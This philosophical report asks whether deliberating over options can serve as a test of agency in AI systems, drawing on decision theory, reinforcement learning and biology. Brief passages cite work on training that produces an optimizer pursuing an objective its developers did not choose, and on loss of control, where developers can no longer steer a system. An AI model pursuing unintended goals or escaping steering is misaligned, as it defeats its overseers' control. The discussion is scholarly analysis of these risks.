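# Deliberation over options as a test for agency in AI systems

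## What the deliberation test claims

Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists use the word "agent" for things that act, rather than merely move or get moved, but they disagree about which things qualify. People count as agents and falling rocks don't, but whether thermostats, bacteria, chess programs and the language models behind chatbots count depends on the definition. One proposal, which this report calls the deliberation test, defines agency by the process that leads to an action. Under this test, a system counts as an agent if it represents several actions it could take, predicts what each would bring about, compares them and acts on the comparison.

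Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, make the idea precise. Under the necessary conditions they propose, an agent must be able to build a world model, which is an internal representation of its surroundings and its own place in them. It must also be able to use that model to work out the likely consequences of alternative actions, and to reliably perform the action with the highest expected utility. On their account, an agent deliberates by making a copy of its world model for each action it might take and simulating the action in that copy. Quantum theory forbids the perfect copying of an unknown quantum state, and partly for that reason they conclude that no purely quantum system could be an agent. Their argument requires only necessary conditions, but the deliberation test goes further and treats any system that meets these conditions as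 an agent.

### Walking or taking the bus

Their illustration is a person deciding how to get to campus. The chance of rain is 0.8. Getting wet has a utility of −10, a number for how bad the person finds it, and exercise has a utility of +5. A walk in the rain brings both, for a total of −5, and a dry walk brings +5. The expected utility of an action is the probability of each possible outcome times its utility, summed over the outcomes:

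E(walk) = (0.8 × −5) + (0.2 × 5) = −3

Adlam and colleagues give no figure for the bus; they say only that the person should take it if its expected utility is higher. But their assumptions supply one. For the purposes of the sum the person cares about nothing except staying dry and getting exercise. A bus passenger stays dry and gets no exercise, which comes to 0 in any weather. Since 0 is more than −3, the person takes the bus. (With a chance of rain *p*, walking is worth 5 − 10*p*, so the two choices tie at 0.5 and walking wins on any better forecast.)

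Hardly anyone does this arithmetic on the doorstep, and Adlam and colleagues call the formula an unrealistic idealisation. They require only the ability to pick the best action reliably, so a person who sometimes chooses badly still qualifies.

An investigator could look for four separate things in this example. The person has two options, where an option is an action that a system represents as one it could take now. The person predicts the results of each, compares them (−3 against 0), and boards the bus because of the comparison. This last part is the control condition, which requires the comparison to cause the action, not just to occur. Someone who has taken the bus every morning for ten years might do the same sums at the stop and then board out of habit. An investigator could distinguish the two cases by changing the forecast. At a 0.2 chance of rain, walking is worth +3, so a person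 whose comparison controls the action will now walk, while a person acting out of habit will still board.

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, states the general idea behind this check. A mental state is the difference-making cause of an action if the person would not have acted without it and would still have acted with it in other similar circumstances. In his example, an intention to vote "yes" in a committee leads a person to raise an arm. If the result of the comparison takes the place of the intention, an experimenter can examine the control condition by varying that result and observing the action. Adlam and colleagues leave the causal link between the comparison and the action implicit. Their wording would admit a system that models and evaluates its actions but reliably takes the best one through some unconnected mechanism, though they surely don't intend this.

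Good results do not establish any of the four parts. Adlam and colleagues compared small quantum circuits designed to turn an unknown state into a fixed target state. One circuit tries two operations on copies of the state and uses both results to choose between them. Another tries only one operation and defaults to the other if the trial goes badly, so they call it a proto-agent. Over 26 test states, with perfect copies available, both circuits had an average fidelity of 2/3, where 1 is a perfect match to the target, with a worst case of 1/2 and a best case of 1. An observer could not tell from the scores alone which circuit had tried both operations.

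### Kinds of agent

Computer scientists have long used "agent" more broadly. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their artificial intelligence textbook, Russell and Norvig apply the term to anything one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. They then rank designs by how the system selects its actions, often using an automated taxi as the example.

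The simplest type, at the bottom, is the simple reflex agent, such as a thermostat, which follows fixed rules about its current input. A driving agent of this type brakes whenever the brake lights ahead come on. A model-based reflex agent also has fixed rules, but it keeps track of what it cannot currently see. For instance, it might store the previous video frame so it can detect that two red lights have just appeared. A goal-based agent has a destination and a model of where each turn leads, and it selects the turn that gets it there. This makes it more flexible than a reflex agent. When rain makes the brakes less effective, one update to the model changes every behaviour that depends on braking, whereas a programmer would have to rewrite many of the reflex agent's rules. The utility-based agent, at the top, scores how good each outcome is, so it can prefer the quicker, safer or cheaper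 of several routes to the same destination.

Adlam and colleagues place their conception of agency nearest to this top rung. The goal-based taxi is harder to classify. It has options and predicts their results, but it compares them crudely, since a route either reaches the destination or does not. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) describes the thermostat as merely reacting, with no capacity to evaluate alternatives.

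Russell and Norvig do not treat any rung as the boundary of agency. They use the notion of an agent as a tool for analysing systems. One could describe a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4", but the description would teach us nothing about it. A higher rung also does not guarantee better performance. They describe a reflex vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, which sucks if its square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other. It scores one point per clean square per time step. No agent could be expected to score higher in that world, even though this one has no representation of its score.

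Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, replace the ladder with a profile of seven capacities, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree. Four of them come close to the deliberation test: representing the environment and the behaviours available in it, having goals, assigning expected values to the behaviours, and selecting on that basis. The test leaves out planning over time, learning from surprises, and autonomy. On their account, even a robotic vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room has some claim to be called an agent. Adlam and colleagues also concede that, outside quantum physics, the distinction between modelling one's environment and extrapolating from past cases is a matter of degree. A yes-or-no test will therefore have to set a threshold.

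### Three claims the evidence might support

If an investigator finds all four parts in an AI system, the most modest conclusion is that the system is goal-directed, meaning that it acts in ways that tend to bring about some outcome and adjusts when circumstances change. Deliberation is good evidence for this, unless the system's predictions are so poor that its choices don't tend to bring about any particular outcome. But goal-directedness does not require deliberation. Bacteria reliably avoid noxious stimuli, and Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, counts that as goal-directedness in a minimal sense. He reserves the term "goal-directed control" for systems that represent the value of outcomes, separately represent which actions lead to which outcomes, and use both to calculate the expected value of each possible action. This is nearly the same as the deliberation test. It contrasts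 with habitual control, in which a system has learned which actions tend to work well in which situations but does not explicitly represent the valuable states those actions might bring about.

A stronger conclusion is that the system is an agent in the sense most philosophers intend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry traces the standard conception to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. On this conception, an agent is something that can act intentionally, and acting intentionally is closely tied to acting for a reason. Someone who turns on a light and alerts a burglar without meaning to has still done both things, because the event was intentional under the description "turning on the light". The standard theory adds that an action is intentional if the right mental states, such as beliefs, desires and intentions, cause it in the right way. This causal claim is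 much like the control condition.

Whether deliberation in the test's sense amounts to acting for reasons is disputed. Patrick Butlin, whose work Dung discusses, argues that some reinforcement learning systems already act for reasons. These systems learn by reward and represent which states follow from which actions. Butlin argues that they choose on the basis of facts that count in favour of their actions, given their goals. Dung replies that this is only goal-directed control again. He proposes a much richer set of conditions as sufficient for intentional agency, namely that the system has beliefs that belong to it as a whole and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them. He leaves open whether a simpler system could qualify in another way. If Dung is right, a system could pass the deliberation test and still fall short of agency in the philosophers' sense.

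The boldest conclusion is that the system is responsible for what it does, meaning that it is a proper target of praise, blame or liability. A faulty cable can cause a fire without being responsible in this sense. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) treats all of these claims as one. It says that agency implies an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, alternative outcomes, a moment of conscious decision and ultimately responsibility, and that AI systems lack agency because people set their "intentions" from outside and because the systems behave deterministically. Determinism is a separate dispute, in which List defends the reality of alternatives. The argument about outside intentions is much weaker once the claims are separated. A passenger sets the taxi's destination, which may be a good reason not to blame the taxi for going there, but the taxi still compares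 routes and takes another when a road closes.

### Indicator or definition

A test is operational when it specifies a procedure for deciding whether a concept applies. The physicist Percy Bridgman went further in 1927 and wrote that a concept means nothing more than the operations that measure it. Philosophers and psychologists now commonly regard that view as extreme, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) entry, but a milder practice survived. For example, the psychologist Edward Tolman measured hunger in experiments as time since the last feeding, without denying that hunger is also a feeling. The deliberation test becomes operational in this milder sense once someone specifies which observations would show whether each of its parts is present.

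The drawback of Bridgman's stronger version is that if a procedure defines a concept, nobody can sensibly ask whether the procedure measures it correctly. Psychologists call that question construct validity, and *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies it to the benchmarks used to grade language models, asking, for example, whether a test of "reasoning" measures reasoning. If deliberation defined agency, nobody could sensibly ask whether a test for deliberation measures agency, and no bacterium or chess program could be a counterexample.

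List distinguishes between indicating an ability and constituting it. His driving licence indicates that he can drive, but it does not constitute that ability. He applies this distinction to the intentional stance, Daniel Dennett's name for predicting a system by treating it as having beliefs and desires. Dennett sometimes takes agency to consist in the success of such predictions. List takes their success as evidence of agency, much as the success of explanations that invoke gravity is evidence that gravity exists. The deliberation test can be read in either way, but the evidential reading is more useful because it allows for errors in both directions, just as some licence holders can no longer drive and some good drivers never sat the exam. One can then ask how often each kind of error occurs, and for which of the three claims.

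### Terms for the experiments

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as layers of connected nodes. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, when the network makes mistakes. People don't write the resulting rules by hand, so they can't simply read them to find out whether a network compares options.

A policy is the rule, learned or programmed, that gives a system's action in each situation. Two systems can share a policy but work differently inside. For example, a traveller who looks up the forecast in a printed table of routes would go the same way as one who calculates which route to take. Look-ahead means using representations of future moves to choose the present one. Researchers search for it with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a piece of information from a network's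 internal activity. In a network that picks routes to campus, a probe might recover the predicted chance of getting wet. That would show that the information is present, but the network might not use it. An intervention changes the internal activity to see whether behaviour changes as predicted. If overwriting "wet" with "dry" changes the output from bus to walk, that is evidence that the network meets the control condition as well.

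A language model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it answers or acts, looks like a short cut to detecting deliberation. For example, a model may write out the case for walking and the case for taking the bus. That text records a comparison, but the comparison may have no effect on what the model then does.

### Why the question matters

Policy documents mostly use "AI agent" to describe what a product can do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses it for an AI that can plan towards goals, carry out multi-step tasks adaptively and interact with its environment with little or no human oversight. Safety researchers often need to know more than what a system can do. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, argues that dangerous agency requires three ingredients together: intelligence,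 goal-directedness, and affordances, roughly the actions open to a system. It proposes an AI deliberately built without goal-directedness, but grants that agentic behaviour could still arise in it unexpectedly. Anyone certifying such a system would need a way to detect goals its builders did not intend.

The process behind a system's behaviour also affects how well people can steer it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) defines loss of control as the point at which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer what a system does. A system that follows fixed rules tends to get stuck when something blocks it. A system that compares the predicted results of its options moves on to the next-best one, as the traveller walks when the bus does not come. Its developers may never have considered that option.

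When people assign blame, how an act came about can matter more than the harm it did. List notes that courts distinguish a premeditated crime from an injury caused by a sleepwalker, even where the victim is no better off. A company whose trading system ruined a client might therefore try to shift blame onto the system by showing that it had weighed the trade against doing nothing. *AI Narrative Breakdown* warns that calling such systems "agents" draws attention away from the organisations that program, buy and deploy them. Evidence that the system deliberated would not establish what the company knew about the system or could have prevented.

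## What counts as deliberating

One could stretch the words "represents", "predicts" and "compares" to cover a thermostat, which compares a room's temperature with a setting. Writers who have tried to define deliberation more tightly disagree about whether plants, bacteria and chess programs deliberate. Working through a small decision in three ways makes it easier to see what they disagree about.

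### One decision, three processes

A delivery robot leaves its depot and can turn left or right. If it turns left, it loses 1 point for climbing a ramp to a corridor with parcels worth 6 points and 2 points. If it turns right, it gains 1 point for dropping off a letter on the way to a corridor with parcels worth 3 points and 1 point. It has time to deliver only one parcel. The best plan is to turn left and deliver the 6-point parcel, for a total of 5 points.

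A robot with a reflex rule turns left because its program contains the line "at the depot, turn left". The programmer may have compared the left and right routes, but the robot does not, and its program does not include the right turn.

A robot with stored action values keeps a number for each turn, 5 for left and 4 for right. Over many earlier trips, it raised a number when the turn went better than expected and lowered it when the turn went worse. At the depot it takes the turn with the larger number. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013), a review of research on how people and animals choose, describes this method as replacing computation with memory. The 5 summarizes how left turns have gone, but it doesn't represent a ramp or a parcel.

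A robot that uses tree search has a model of where each action leads and what reward it would receive there. *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, a study of how people plan, gives the standard rule that an action's value is its immediate reward plus the value of the best action available afterwards.

V(left) = −1 + max(6, 2) = 5

V(right) = 1 + max(3, 1) = 4

All three robots turn left. *Models of morality* (Crockett, 2013) describes three similar systems in the human brain and notes that they often favour the same action. To tell the robots apart, an observer has to change something. Suppose the depot announces that the 6-point parcel has gone. The searching robot removes it from its map, recalculates the left turn as −1 + 2 = 1, and goes right. The robot with stored values has no entry for parcels to update, so it keeps turning left until enough low-scoring trips have lowered its value for left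 from 5 to below 4. The reflex robot keeps turning left until someone rewrites its rule.

The searching robot meets all four parts of the deliberation test, and the reflex robot meets none. The robot with stored values has two options, compares them and acts on the comparison. But it predicts only a total score, not what would happen after either turn. Much of the disagreement over definitions is about systems like this one.

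### Propose, promote, act

The AI safety researcher Oliver Sourbut, whose *Deliberation Everywhere* applies one scheme to everything from rust to parliaments, splits deliberation into three steps. He writes each as a function, with its input to the left of the arrow and its output to the right:

Propose: S → Δ{X}

Promote: S → {X} → {V}

Act: {X × V} → A

S is the system's state. The first function turns S into a collection of one or more proposals, {X}. The Δ means "distribution over", so chance can affect which proposals come up. The second function gives each proposal a weight, V, which is usually a number. The third turns the weighted proposals into activity, A.

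For the robot with stored values, S is "at the depot", {X} is left and right, {V} is 5 and 4, and A is the left turn. The functions apply to the searching robot in the same way. The weights can come from any criterion, so the scheme does not distinguish a system that predicts results from one that looks up a score. Sourbut expects good deliberators to model the parts of their surroundings that matter to their goals, but he treats this modelling as a way to improve deliberation rather than as part of its definition.

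When there is only one proposal, as with the reflex robot, there is nothing to weigh it against, and Sourbut calls the result a reaction. He counts reactions as degenerate cases of deliberation and admits that the scheme then applies to essentially everything, because even a rock always "proposes" to do what a rock would do. He therefore reserves the term "proper" deliberation for systems with more than one proposal.

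One of his examples of a reaction is a single step of gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks. Each step calculates one direction in which to adjust the network's weights and moves them that way, without comparing it with others. Natural selection tries many variants, so it counts as proper deliberation in his sense, but it uses far more resources for comparable results. His explanation is that good proposals can make up for a lack of comparison, and the gradient is an excellent guess, whereas mutations are close to random.

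Even proper deliberation is a broad category. Sourbut includes climbing plants, which send out tendrils in many directions, test each for light and support, and grow where conditions are good. He also includes ant colonies, which use scent trails to concentrate workers on the best food sources, though no individual ant needs to compare anything. A test that a climbing plant can pass would tell us little about a language model, though these comparisons may be real.

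### Searching for a high score

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) give a narrower definition, that of an optimizer, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. A system is an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or the like for those that score high on an objective it represents explicitly. They are concerned that training might produce a network that is itself an optimizer, with an objective its developers did not choose.

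On their definition, a system must run a search to be an optimizer, however it behaves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because its designer did the searching. One can always infer some objective from a thing's behaviour, but for a bottle cap this might be no more than "behave like a bottle cap". The reflex robot also runs no search, so it is not an optimizer, even though it takes the same route as the robot with the map.

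Taken literally, the definition also includes the robot with stored values, which searches two possible outputs for the one with the higher score. But the paper's examples imply that picking the largest number from a list is not enough. Hubinger and colleagues say that a model which learns the right output for each input separately will never be an optimizer. They also suggest that a network that outputs a value for each action would plausibly need to learn something like tree search to play chess well, and would then become an optimizer. They concede that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists. They also say it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for what worries them, a system that pushes the world coherently towards an unsafe objective.

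Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of agents, replied in *Selection vs Control* that this definition covers only one of two kinds of optimization. In selection, a process constructs a candidate, finds out how good it is and tries again, and only the final choice matters. In control, a process gets a single run, and every adjustment counts. His example is a heat-seeking missile, which can't fly several paths and keep the best. (This sense of "control" is unrelated to the control condition, which concerns what causes an action.) If a missile tracked its target with a simple world model and steered by a formula, without ever trying out an alternative, it would have no goal by Hubinger and colleagues' definition. Demski thinks things start to resemble agents before they start to search. He puts plants in this middle ground, as something like very complex thermostats, whereas Sourbut thinks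 they compare alternatives.

Demski could not find a criterion that cleanly separates selection from control. Selection often involves perfect feedback about each candidate, but a chess program selects moves using rough estimates, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer would still be a controller. Selection also can't be defined as a process in which only the end result matters, because natural selection has no end result. He suggests that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system. On this view, a chess program is a controller when one asks how well it plays against an opponent and a selector when one asks how it picks a move. Only the question of how it picks a move matters for the deliberation test.

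### Weighing several goals

The philosopher Hugh Desmond wants a concept of agency for biology. In *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency*, he takes deliberating to mean weighing several goals, with no single goal directing the process, rather than finding whatever best serves an objective. His model is a judge who considers the particulars of a case before passing sentence. A judge who follows a rule to take 25% off the sentence whenever there are three mitigating factors is only calculating, because the lawmaker who wrote the rule did the deliberating. Desmond thinks maximising utility is also only calculating, because once someone has assigned the utilities and adopted the rule "maximise", there is nothing left to deliberate about.

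The person choosing between walking and the bus would therefore fail his test. The reason must be that the weights of −10 and +5 were already set when the decision began, since the person doesn't lack goals and weighs staying dry against getting exercise.

Desmond's animal example is a gazelle that is grazing when a lion approaches. Evolution has given it mechanisms for feeding and for fleeing, but perhaps no rule for this mixture of hunger and danger. Desmond calls this a symmetry between goals, which the gazelle breaks by acting. He considers the objection that a rock balanced on a precipice also falls one way or the other. He answers that the laws of motion settle in advance what the rock will do, whereas the question about the gazelle is whether natural selection has settled what it will do.

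He then applies the idea to the bacterium *E. coli*, which moves towards some chemicals and away from others, a behaviour called chemotaxis. The bacterium swims in runs, broken by tumbles that turn it in a random direction. *Optimal chemotactic responses in stochastic environments* explains that it tumbles less often when the concentration of an attractant is rising, so runs towards the source last longer. Desmond points out that several signals compete in what seems like a simple reflex. One type of receptor draws the bacterium towards the amino acid aspartate and away from metal ions, and another draws it towards serine and away from leucine. When signals conflict, the bacteria sometimes pause, which he takes as a sign of symmetry.

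Evidence that the signals interact does not establish that the bacterium weighs them in Desmond's sense. *Collective responses of bacteria to a local source of conflicting effectors* describes earlier experiments in which more cells entered a tube of repellent if it also contained an attractant. Adding attraction and repulsion by a fixed rule would produce the same result. Desmond leaves the question open until there are detailed studies of how individual bacteria behave in precisely controlled conditions.

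The deliberation test can be applied without those studies. The bacterium responds to whether the concentration is rising or falling, and does not compare one direction with another. Its new directions are random, and nothing in the described mechanism predicts where a run will lead. So it has no options and makes no predictions, regardless of what natural selection settled. Neither this test nor Desmond's is a stricter version of the other. The commuter passes the deliberation test but fails Desmond's, and the bacterium fails the deliberation test but might pass his.

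Desmond's criterion is also awkward to apply to AI because it depends on where a process came from. It could classify two gazelles with identical brains differently if natural selection had shaped the tie-breaking mechanism in only one of them. Desmond lists artificial intelligence among the automata, which follow rules that someone or something else laid down. But he allows that evolution could produce a capacity to deliberate without fixing how it resolves each case. By the same reasoning, training might produce a network that resolves conflicts its training never covered.

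### Five hard cases

The four parts of the deliberation test come apart in the following systems.

| System | Options | Predicted results | Comparison of options | Comparison causes action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | No | No |
| Network that outputs a value for each action | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chess program that searches a tree | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sampler that keeps the best of ten answers | Yes | Depends on the scorer | Yes | Yes |
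| Natural selection | No | No | Only in effect | Not as a separate step |

The thermostat compares a temperature with a setting, which is different from comparing heating the room with not heating it.

The network that outputs a value for each action is like the robot with stored values, but on a larger scale. Adlam and colleagues, who require an agent to have a world model, argue that a table could not replace such a network in a complex environment. A table of best actions for the trip to campus would need an entry for every combination of weather, delays and aims, and thirty yes-or-no facts make more than a billion combinations. A successful system must instead encode how each action's value varies with the circumstances, for instance that rain makes walking worse. They conclude that it must in effect contain a world model.

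That conclusion goes too far, because a network could encode the effect of rain as an amount to subtract from the score for walking, without representing wet books. Adlam and colleagues make a stronger argument about new goals. If the commuter suddenly wants to meet a friend who is on the bus, the commuter can still use a model of where each option leads, but not the old scores for walking and riding.

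The form of a system's output also does not show whether the system searches. Hubinger and colleagues describe TreeQN, which outputs a value for each action but calculates those values by searching a tree of predicted states. Its designers built the search in. Whether ordinary training would produce a search depends partly on the task. Simple rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, so a network gains nothing by searching. In Hubinger and colleagues' toy model, training has a budget P, and teaching the network to do an amount x of its own searching uses f(x) of that budget. Training spreads the rest across N different situations, so each gets (P − f(x))/N. Each situation also gets the full x, because the network applies all of its own search to the situation it is facing. The more varied the situations, the more useful search is. This deliberately crude model gives a reason to look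 for search in a network, but does not show that any network has it.

The chess program is the clearest case of deliberation. It works out the positions that possible moves lead to, scores them and plays the move that comes out best. This qualifies under every definition here except Desmond's, which counts it as calculation. However, the program can rarely search to the end of the game, so it relies on an estimate of how good the position is where the search stops. That estimate has much in common with a stored value.

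The sampler consists of a language model that writes ten answers and a scoring program that sends the best one to the user. Sourbut regards most generative models as reactive when they produce a single output, and describes picking among several outputs as a way to build a deliberator from a reactive part. Whether the sampler predicts anything depends on the scorer. A scorer that counts spelling mistakes assesses only the answer itself, while one that estimates whether the user's software will run after the user follows the advice predicts a result. In either case, the comparison belongs to the whole system, not the language model. If a person picks the answer, that person does some of the deliberating.

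Demski would class the sampler as a filter, the most basic kind of selection. Its power is limited because it has only one round. If answer quality follows a bell curve and the scorer is perfect, the best of ten answers will average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a hundred only about 2.5.

The definitions disagree most sharply about natural selection. Demski says it is obviously a selection process, and Sourbut calls it the "ur-deliberator". But its variants are living organisms, not representations of organisms. Their survival or death both evaluates them and changes the population, so there is no separate comparison for an experimenter to alter. Hubinger and colleagues use evolution as an analogy for an optimizer, but say the analogy would not survive intense scrutiny. One reason is that nothing in evolution explicitly represents fitness as an objective. Under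 the deliberation test, natural selection is not an agent.

### How much is enough

Searching and looking up a score differ in degree. Dolan and Dayan treat them as ends of a spectrum, and many systems could lie in between. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* proposes a planner that searches only the branches most likely to be worth the effort and uses stored values for the rest. A delivery robot built this way might use its map to work out a score for turning left, but look up a stored score of 4 for turning right.

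Depth of search varies too. *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* includes a model in which the planner may stop at each step, with some fixed probability, and count everything beyond as zero. If *g* is the chance of stopping after the first turn, the robot's average values become:

V(left) = −1 + 6(1 − *g*)

V(right) = 1 + 3(1 − *g*)

When *g* is 0, the robot searches fully and turns left, as before. The two turns tie when *g* is one third. Above that, the right turn looks better because the robot too often sees the ramp and misses the parcel. The robot still deliberates to some degree at every value of *g* below 1.

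A threshold can still keep the test from being trivial. A system should count as deliberating on a given occasion only if it represents at least two options, ranks them partly by what it predicts each would bring about, and acts because of the ranking. Rocks, reflexes and single steps of gradient descent fail because they don't represent two options. The prediction requirement also excludes systems that rank options only by stored values, and the scorer that counts spelling mistakes. An investigator can check whether a system meets the prediction requirement by intervening on its predictions, without retraining it.

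The threshold for deliberating is low. A heating controller passes the test if it simulates the next hour with the boiler on and again with it off, then picks whichever leaves the room closer to its setting. A programmer could write one in an afternoon. Anyone who takes the deliberation test as a definition of agency has to accept this controller as an agent or demand more options or more steps, and it is hard to see why four steps should make an agent when three do not. The controller is less of a problem if the test only provides evidence of agency, because deliberating about one switch an hour ahead can count as weak evidence.

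## What counts as an option

A heating controller that simulates the next hour with the boiler on, and again with it off, appears to have two options. But it is a deterministic program, so the same readings and the same memory contents always lead it to the same action. That suggests an argument against applying the deliberation test to any such program:

1. A system deliberates only if it could take at least two different actions.
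2. The state and input of a deterministic program guarantee one particular action.
3. If something guarantees that a system will take one action, the system could not take any other.
4. Therefore, a deterministic program never deliberates.

Adding a random number generator to the controller would not solve the problem. It would make the boiler harder to predict, but a setting chosen by chance does not come from the comparison. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) raise the same difficulty for decision theorists, who usually begin with a list of available actions. If a deterministic procedure will select exactly one action, which actions "could" it have taken? They leave the question open and assume that someone supplies the list.

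The definition of an option weakens the first premise because it requires only that a system *represent* each action as one it could take, and the controller represents both settings. But if representing an action as an option means representing it as undetermined, a deterministic program can deliberate only if it misrepresents its own situation.

### Open as far as the deliberator can tell

Several philosophers think human deliberators are committed to that belief. Peter van Inwagen held that someone who deliberates assumes that the past and the laws of nature do not yet settle what they will do. He concluded that people who reject free will contradict themselves whenever they deliberate, which condemns them to "a life of perpetual logical inconsistency".

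In *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives*, Kapitan (1986) replies that deliberators assume something weaker. He imagines a hiker at a fork in the path who says that he can take either branch, depending on which he chooses, and that as far as he can tell, nothing is causing him to choose one of them. Kapitan takes "as far as he can tell" literally. On his analysis, a person treats an action as open if they presume that they would do it if and only if they chose to, and that nothing they believe settles whether they will do it.

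He considers basing the second condition on what the person knows, but rejects that as too weak. Someone who believes they won't fly to Copenhagen tomorrow may not know it, because an emergency could still require the trip. But they don't deliberate about going, because they already believe they won't.

A determinist can satisfy both conditions. Determinists believe that whatever they do is already determined, but they need not have a belief about whether they are determined to take the left branch or the right. Kapitan tests this with the example of Nadia, who is choosing among 32 flavours of ice cream. An astrologer has convinced her that the stars have already ruled out her choosing one of the flavours, but she doesn't know which. On van Inwagen's view, she cannot deliberate about all 32. Kapitan thinks she obviously can, because she is hungry, has likes and dislikes, and will get a good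 flavour only by thinking about it. He admits that intuitions clash and that experimental psychology might have to settle the question.

Nadia's case seems decisive for the deliberation test. Her comparison of flavours still makes a difference to what she eats, whatever the stars have arranged. The heating controller's comparison makes the same kind of difference to what it does. The controller doesn't meet Kapitan's conditions if they are read strictly, because it has no beliefs about its own beliefs. But Kapitan allows that a presumption can be a disposition the person could never put into words. The controller's nearest equivalent to such a disposition is that it stores no verdict about the boiler until both simulations have finished.

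### Possible for the agent

List attacks the third premise, which rules out any other possible action on the ground that one action is guaranteed. He argues from how people explain behaviour. When political scientists explain a vote by the voter's goals, they assume that the voter has a choice between parties, evaluates them in the light of some goal, and picks one on that basis. Evaluating and picking make no sense without a choice, so anyone who explains a system by its goals has already assumed that it has alternatives.

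This is right about the form of such explanations, but an investigator cannot use it to discover options, because anyone who explains the controller this way has already assumed that it has two. In List's account, the evaluation in the second step can also be fast and instinctive, so a robot that only looks up stored scores could fit the scheme without predicting anything. List cares about whether the explanation is good and better than its rivals.

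List reconciles alternatives with determinism by distinguishing levels of description. Suppose a delivery robot has two equally good routes and chooses between them by the last digit of its internal clock. An engineer who knows its complete memory contents can work out which way it will turn. A coarser description, which includes only the robot's location, map and deliveries, is compatible with either turn. List claims that what an agent can do depends on the coarser description, the one used to explain its choices.

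The idea is harder to apply when one route is better. If the robot always takes the route with the higher score, a description that includes the scores and this rule allows only one turn, even at the coarse level. List answers a similar worry about people with an example from his own life. He dislikes alcohol, so his friends can predict that he won't order wine at a restaurant, but he still could. For the robot to be able to take the worse route in the same sense, the relevant description must leave out either the scores or the rule, and it is not obvious why it should.

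List would not credit a chess computer with free will, even though it considers every legal move and plays the one that scores best. He argues that one can describe it equally well, without mentioning choice, as a device that maps each position to the next. He recommends attributing choice only where that clearly explains more. But he treats explanations that appeal to choice only as evidence of agency. Being able to explain the computer without them is therefore weak evidence that it lacks options, and finding the represented moves in its program is much stronger evidence that it has them.

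John Maier, whom List cites as an ally, takes the notion of an option from decision theory. *Options and Agency* (2022) doesn't define options in terms of anything simpler, but uses them to explain other notions, such as ability. Roughly, a person has the ability to swim if swimming is among their options in a suitable range of situations. Since this approach doesn't define options by what physics leaves open, we can't assume that a guaranteed action removes the other options. According to List, Maier has also argued that AI systems can count as choosing because decision-theoretic models apply to them.

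Modelling a system as choosing among options doesn't show that the system itself represents any, because such models apply too easily. Soares and Fallenstein describe a program that always returns "Low". A modeller can still list three actions for it, High, Medium and Low, with payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, and ask which is best, but only the modeller has represented those options. Soares and Fallenstein go on to ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it would be an agent.

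### "Could" as a label

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has an account of "could" that an investigator can use to look for options in an AI system. He starts from one of the oldest kinds of AI program, a planner that searches for a series of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. The planner counts its basic actions as available from the start. When an action leads to a new state, the planner adds it to the states it has found a way to reach, then looks at what it could do from there. In the same way, a driver in San Jose who knows one road to San Francisco and another from there to Berkeley can plan a trip to Berkeley without leaving home.

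On Yudkowsky's view, "I could get there" is how it feels when your brain has labeled a state as reachable. The label carries an implicit condition, "if I wanted to". In this sense, someone with no wish to die could jump off a cliff, even if it is physically impossible for their brain ever to choose to. He contrasts this with the "could" in "I could have a heart attack at any time", which expresses a probability. The argument against the heating controller conflates the two senses. The controller's designer also can't speed it up by having it directly return the only answer it is able to return, because the program has to work through the consequences of several answers to determine which one that is.

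A label of this kind can be wrong, as when a planner marks a corridor as reachable but someone has locked the door. The account also covers only systems that search, so it doesn't apply to a person who acts from habit and never considers an alternative. Both features are advantages for the deliberation test, which requires a notion of option that a system can lack or get wrong.

### Five dollars or ten

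A planner has to suppose that it takes actions it will not take. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, show that this can go badly wrong in a program that reasons about its own code. The program can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and its only aim is money. It has access to its own source code and that of its surroundings, which pay out whichever bill it takes. It looks for mathematical proofs of what it would get in each case. It takes the $5 if it finds a proof that doing so leads to more money than taking the $10, and otherwise it takes the $10.

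The trouble comes from the meaning of "if" in logic, where "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. "If the program takes $10, it gets $0" is therefore true whenever the program does not take $10. Call the following sentence S: "If the program takes $5, it gets $5, and if it takes $10, it gets $0." The reasoning then goes as follows.

1. Suppose that a proof of S exists.
2. Given enough time, the program finds it. Since 5 is more than 0, the program takes the $5.
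3. It gets $5, so the first half of S is true. It does not take $10, so the second half is true as well.
4. So if a proof of S exists, S is true. The program's formal system can itself prove this.
5. By a result called Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if a proof of S exists, S is true" can also prove S.
6. A proof of S therefore exists, and the program finds it and takes the $5.

Every step in the reasoning is true, including S. The program doesn't take the $10 because it assigns the $10 a value of zero, and it assigns that value because it won't take the $10. More thinking doesn't prevent the error, which appears only when the program searches for long enough.

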